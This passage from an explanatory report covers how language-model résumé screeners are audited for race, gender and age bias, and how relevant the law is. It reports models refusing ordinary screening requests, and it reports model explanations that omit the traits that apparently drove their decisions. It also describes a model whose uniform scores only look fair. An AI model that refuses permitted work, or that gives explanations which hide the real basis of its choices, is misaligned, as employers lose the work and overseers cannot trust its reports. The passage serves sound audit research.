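The evidence on race is also weaker. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users compared with White users. Replaying a message under a new name also keeps the user's wording, so it can't reveal unequal treatment of people who write differently. Dialect produced some of the largest gaps in other audits.

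An employer could use the same method on its own past applications, which would solve the problem of unrealistic materials.

### Reasoning, instructions and removing names

Having the model reason before it answers can remove a gap, but not reliably. When Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gaps caused by Meta's details disappeared. The gaps returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For that test, they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An auditor who tested reasoning only without the stricter rule would have recommended a fix that failed when the employer became more selective.

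An employer also cannot find the bias by reading the models' explanations. The researchers searched them for references to race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points, but it mentioned neither trait in its reasoning in any of the 63 cases where changing the name changed the decision.

When Gan and colleagues required both an answer and an explanation, the two conflicted in 34.2 per cent of responses. In most of these, the answer matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it, so an auditor would measure less bias by reading explanations than by counting choices. This does not prove that the explanations were misleading, since a model can pick a stereotyped answer because the task requires a choice.

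In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to ignore gender did little to reduce a scoring gap in favour of women. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés scored 0.162 points higher on average under women's names (95 per cent interval 0.121 to 0.203), or about one extra point for every six résumés. The instruction reduced this gap by an estimated 0.023 points (interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021), and even the largest reduction in that interval would leave more than half of the gap.

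The researchers also used a privacy filter to replace every name with a placeholder. This made the men's and women's versions identical, so the gap almost disappeared, though 17 per cent of the identical pairs still received different scores at a temperature of zero. The test shows that the filter found the names, but not that removing names would produce equal treatment among real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names, the open-weight models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White ones.

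Replacing names with a placeholder can also make the screening tool fail. GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of requests with the placeholder, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of that part of the analysis.

Developers with access to a model's internal workings have another option. Karvonen and Marks estimated the direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes Black from White applicants, and did the same for gender. They then moved every input to the midpoint along each direction:

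v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v is the list of numbers inside the model, u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all their tests, including the one with colleges. It lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer who rents a model over the internet can't make this change.

### Models that cannot tell applicants apart

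A model can pass a name audit because it gives almost everyone the same answer. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, had the free versions of eight chatbots score three résumés under 18 names and with the name removed. On the two stronger résumés, Grok 3's average score was the same for every group and for the nameless version, which looks perfectly fair.

Webster then tested the résumés against jobs they didn't match. For a human-resources manager job, GPT-4o scored the human-resources résumé 83 out of 100, a call-centre manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. Grok 3 scored them 92, 92 and 89. Since Grok 3's scores barely changed with the applicant's career, they are unlikely to change with the applicant's name.

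Webster concludes that Grok 3 appeared neutral because it was not really evaluating the candidates. That is mostly persuasive, but the model did respond to some content, and it seems to have rewarded vocabulary. It gave only 15 points to a service-industry résumé submitted for a finance director job, but 92 to a similar résumé full of misused finance terms, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Adding a name to the weakest of the three original résumés, where scores had more room to move, lowered its scores by 0.6 to 4.8 points, depending on the group.

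Removing qualifications is a more gradual check. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India and deleted up to three required qualifications from each. The November 2026 audit covered four open-weight models and six answer formats. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the model's average judgement over 20 requests fell after the researchers removed all three qualifications.

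| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Missing qualifications lowered Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores for every job but changed its yes-or-no decisions for only two. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer every time, although its average score for the same person fell from 72.0 to 59.5. A name audit based on yes-or-no answers from either model would have had little chance of finding anything.

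Roy and colleagues compared résumé scores under 400 American first names from five racial and ethnic groups. They found 29 significant differences between groups, all in Nemotron-3-Ultra. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, the model's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports "little or no bias" in any of the models, which leaves out this result. A separate test with Indian surnames found no significant difference by caste.

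The formats that compare candidates had a different weakness, which was that the order of the candidates affected the results. All four models were much more likely to identify the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first, although some of the other answers may have been ties. In lists of four, candidates also did best in last place. In the September audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, being listed first was an advantage, so an auditor can't assume which position a new model will favour.

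Like planting a disparity, deleting a qualification checks whether the audit can detect a difference, but it tests the model as well as the analysis of its answers. An auditor who finds no gap between names can also report how much deleting a qualification changes the model's answers. If the model ignores both the name and the missing qualification, the auditor can't conclude anything about fairness from the null result.

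### When a person has the last word

Employers often leave the final decision to a recruiter, but none of these audits tested that arrangement. The little evidence they cite is discouraging. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on résumé screening in which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. Webster cites another experiment in which about 60 per cent of participants failed to recognise that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when researchers prompted them to look for it.

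A reviewer also sees only one version of each application. If the model scores Keisha Robinson at 78, the reviewer can't know that the same résumé would have scored 85 under another name. Reviewers may still catch obvious errors, such as a finance résumé at the top of a list for a job in human resources, but they can't correct for applicants the model has already removed from the list.

### What the law asks for

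New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must include an impact ratio, normally calculated from real applicants' data, so it is closer to a comparison of hiring records than to a counterfactual swap or a ranking probe. The city's rules also allow test data when an employer has too few past applications, and either method could supply that data.

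An audit's design can affect how large a bias appears. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo is an impact ratio of about 0.98, because most profiles received a yes. A ranking probe with a single winner could produce a much lower ratio from an equally slight preference.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. According to Gao and colleagues, it mainly requires conformity assessments, which check a system against the Act's requirements, and continuing monitoring. These rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to confirm which date applies to them. Repeating a swap with the same applications suits the monitoring requirement best, because a change in the result then points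 to a change in the system. Webster argues that neither the Act nor Local Law 144 fully specifies a test of whether the software can judge applicants at all.

The case against Workday rests on existing discrimination law rather than audit rules. The June 2026 ruling requires the company to answer the claims but does not establish that its software discriminated. Under American law, a plaintiff can argue that an employer treated someone worse because of a protected trait, which is the argument a counterfactual swap most closely resembles. A plaintiff can also argue that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately excluded one group, which calls for selection rates among the people who actually applied. A swap can't supply those rates because it removes every other difference between the groups.

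Older workers are among the plaintiffs, but name-based audits reveal little about age bias. The age tests by Guey and colleagues were also inconclusive. In the forced hiring choice, the models tended to pick the younger candidate, but their answers on BiasLab leaned toward older people. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not choose between the candidates.
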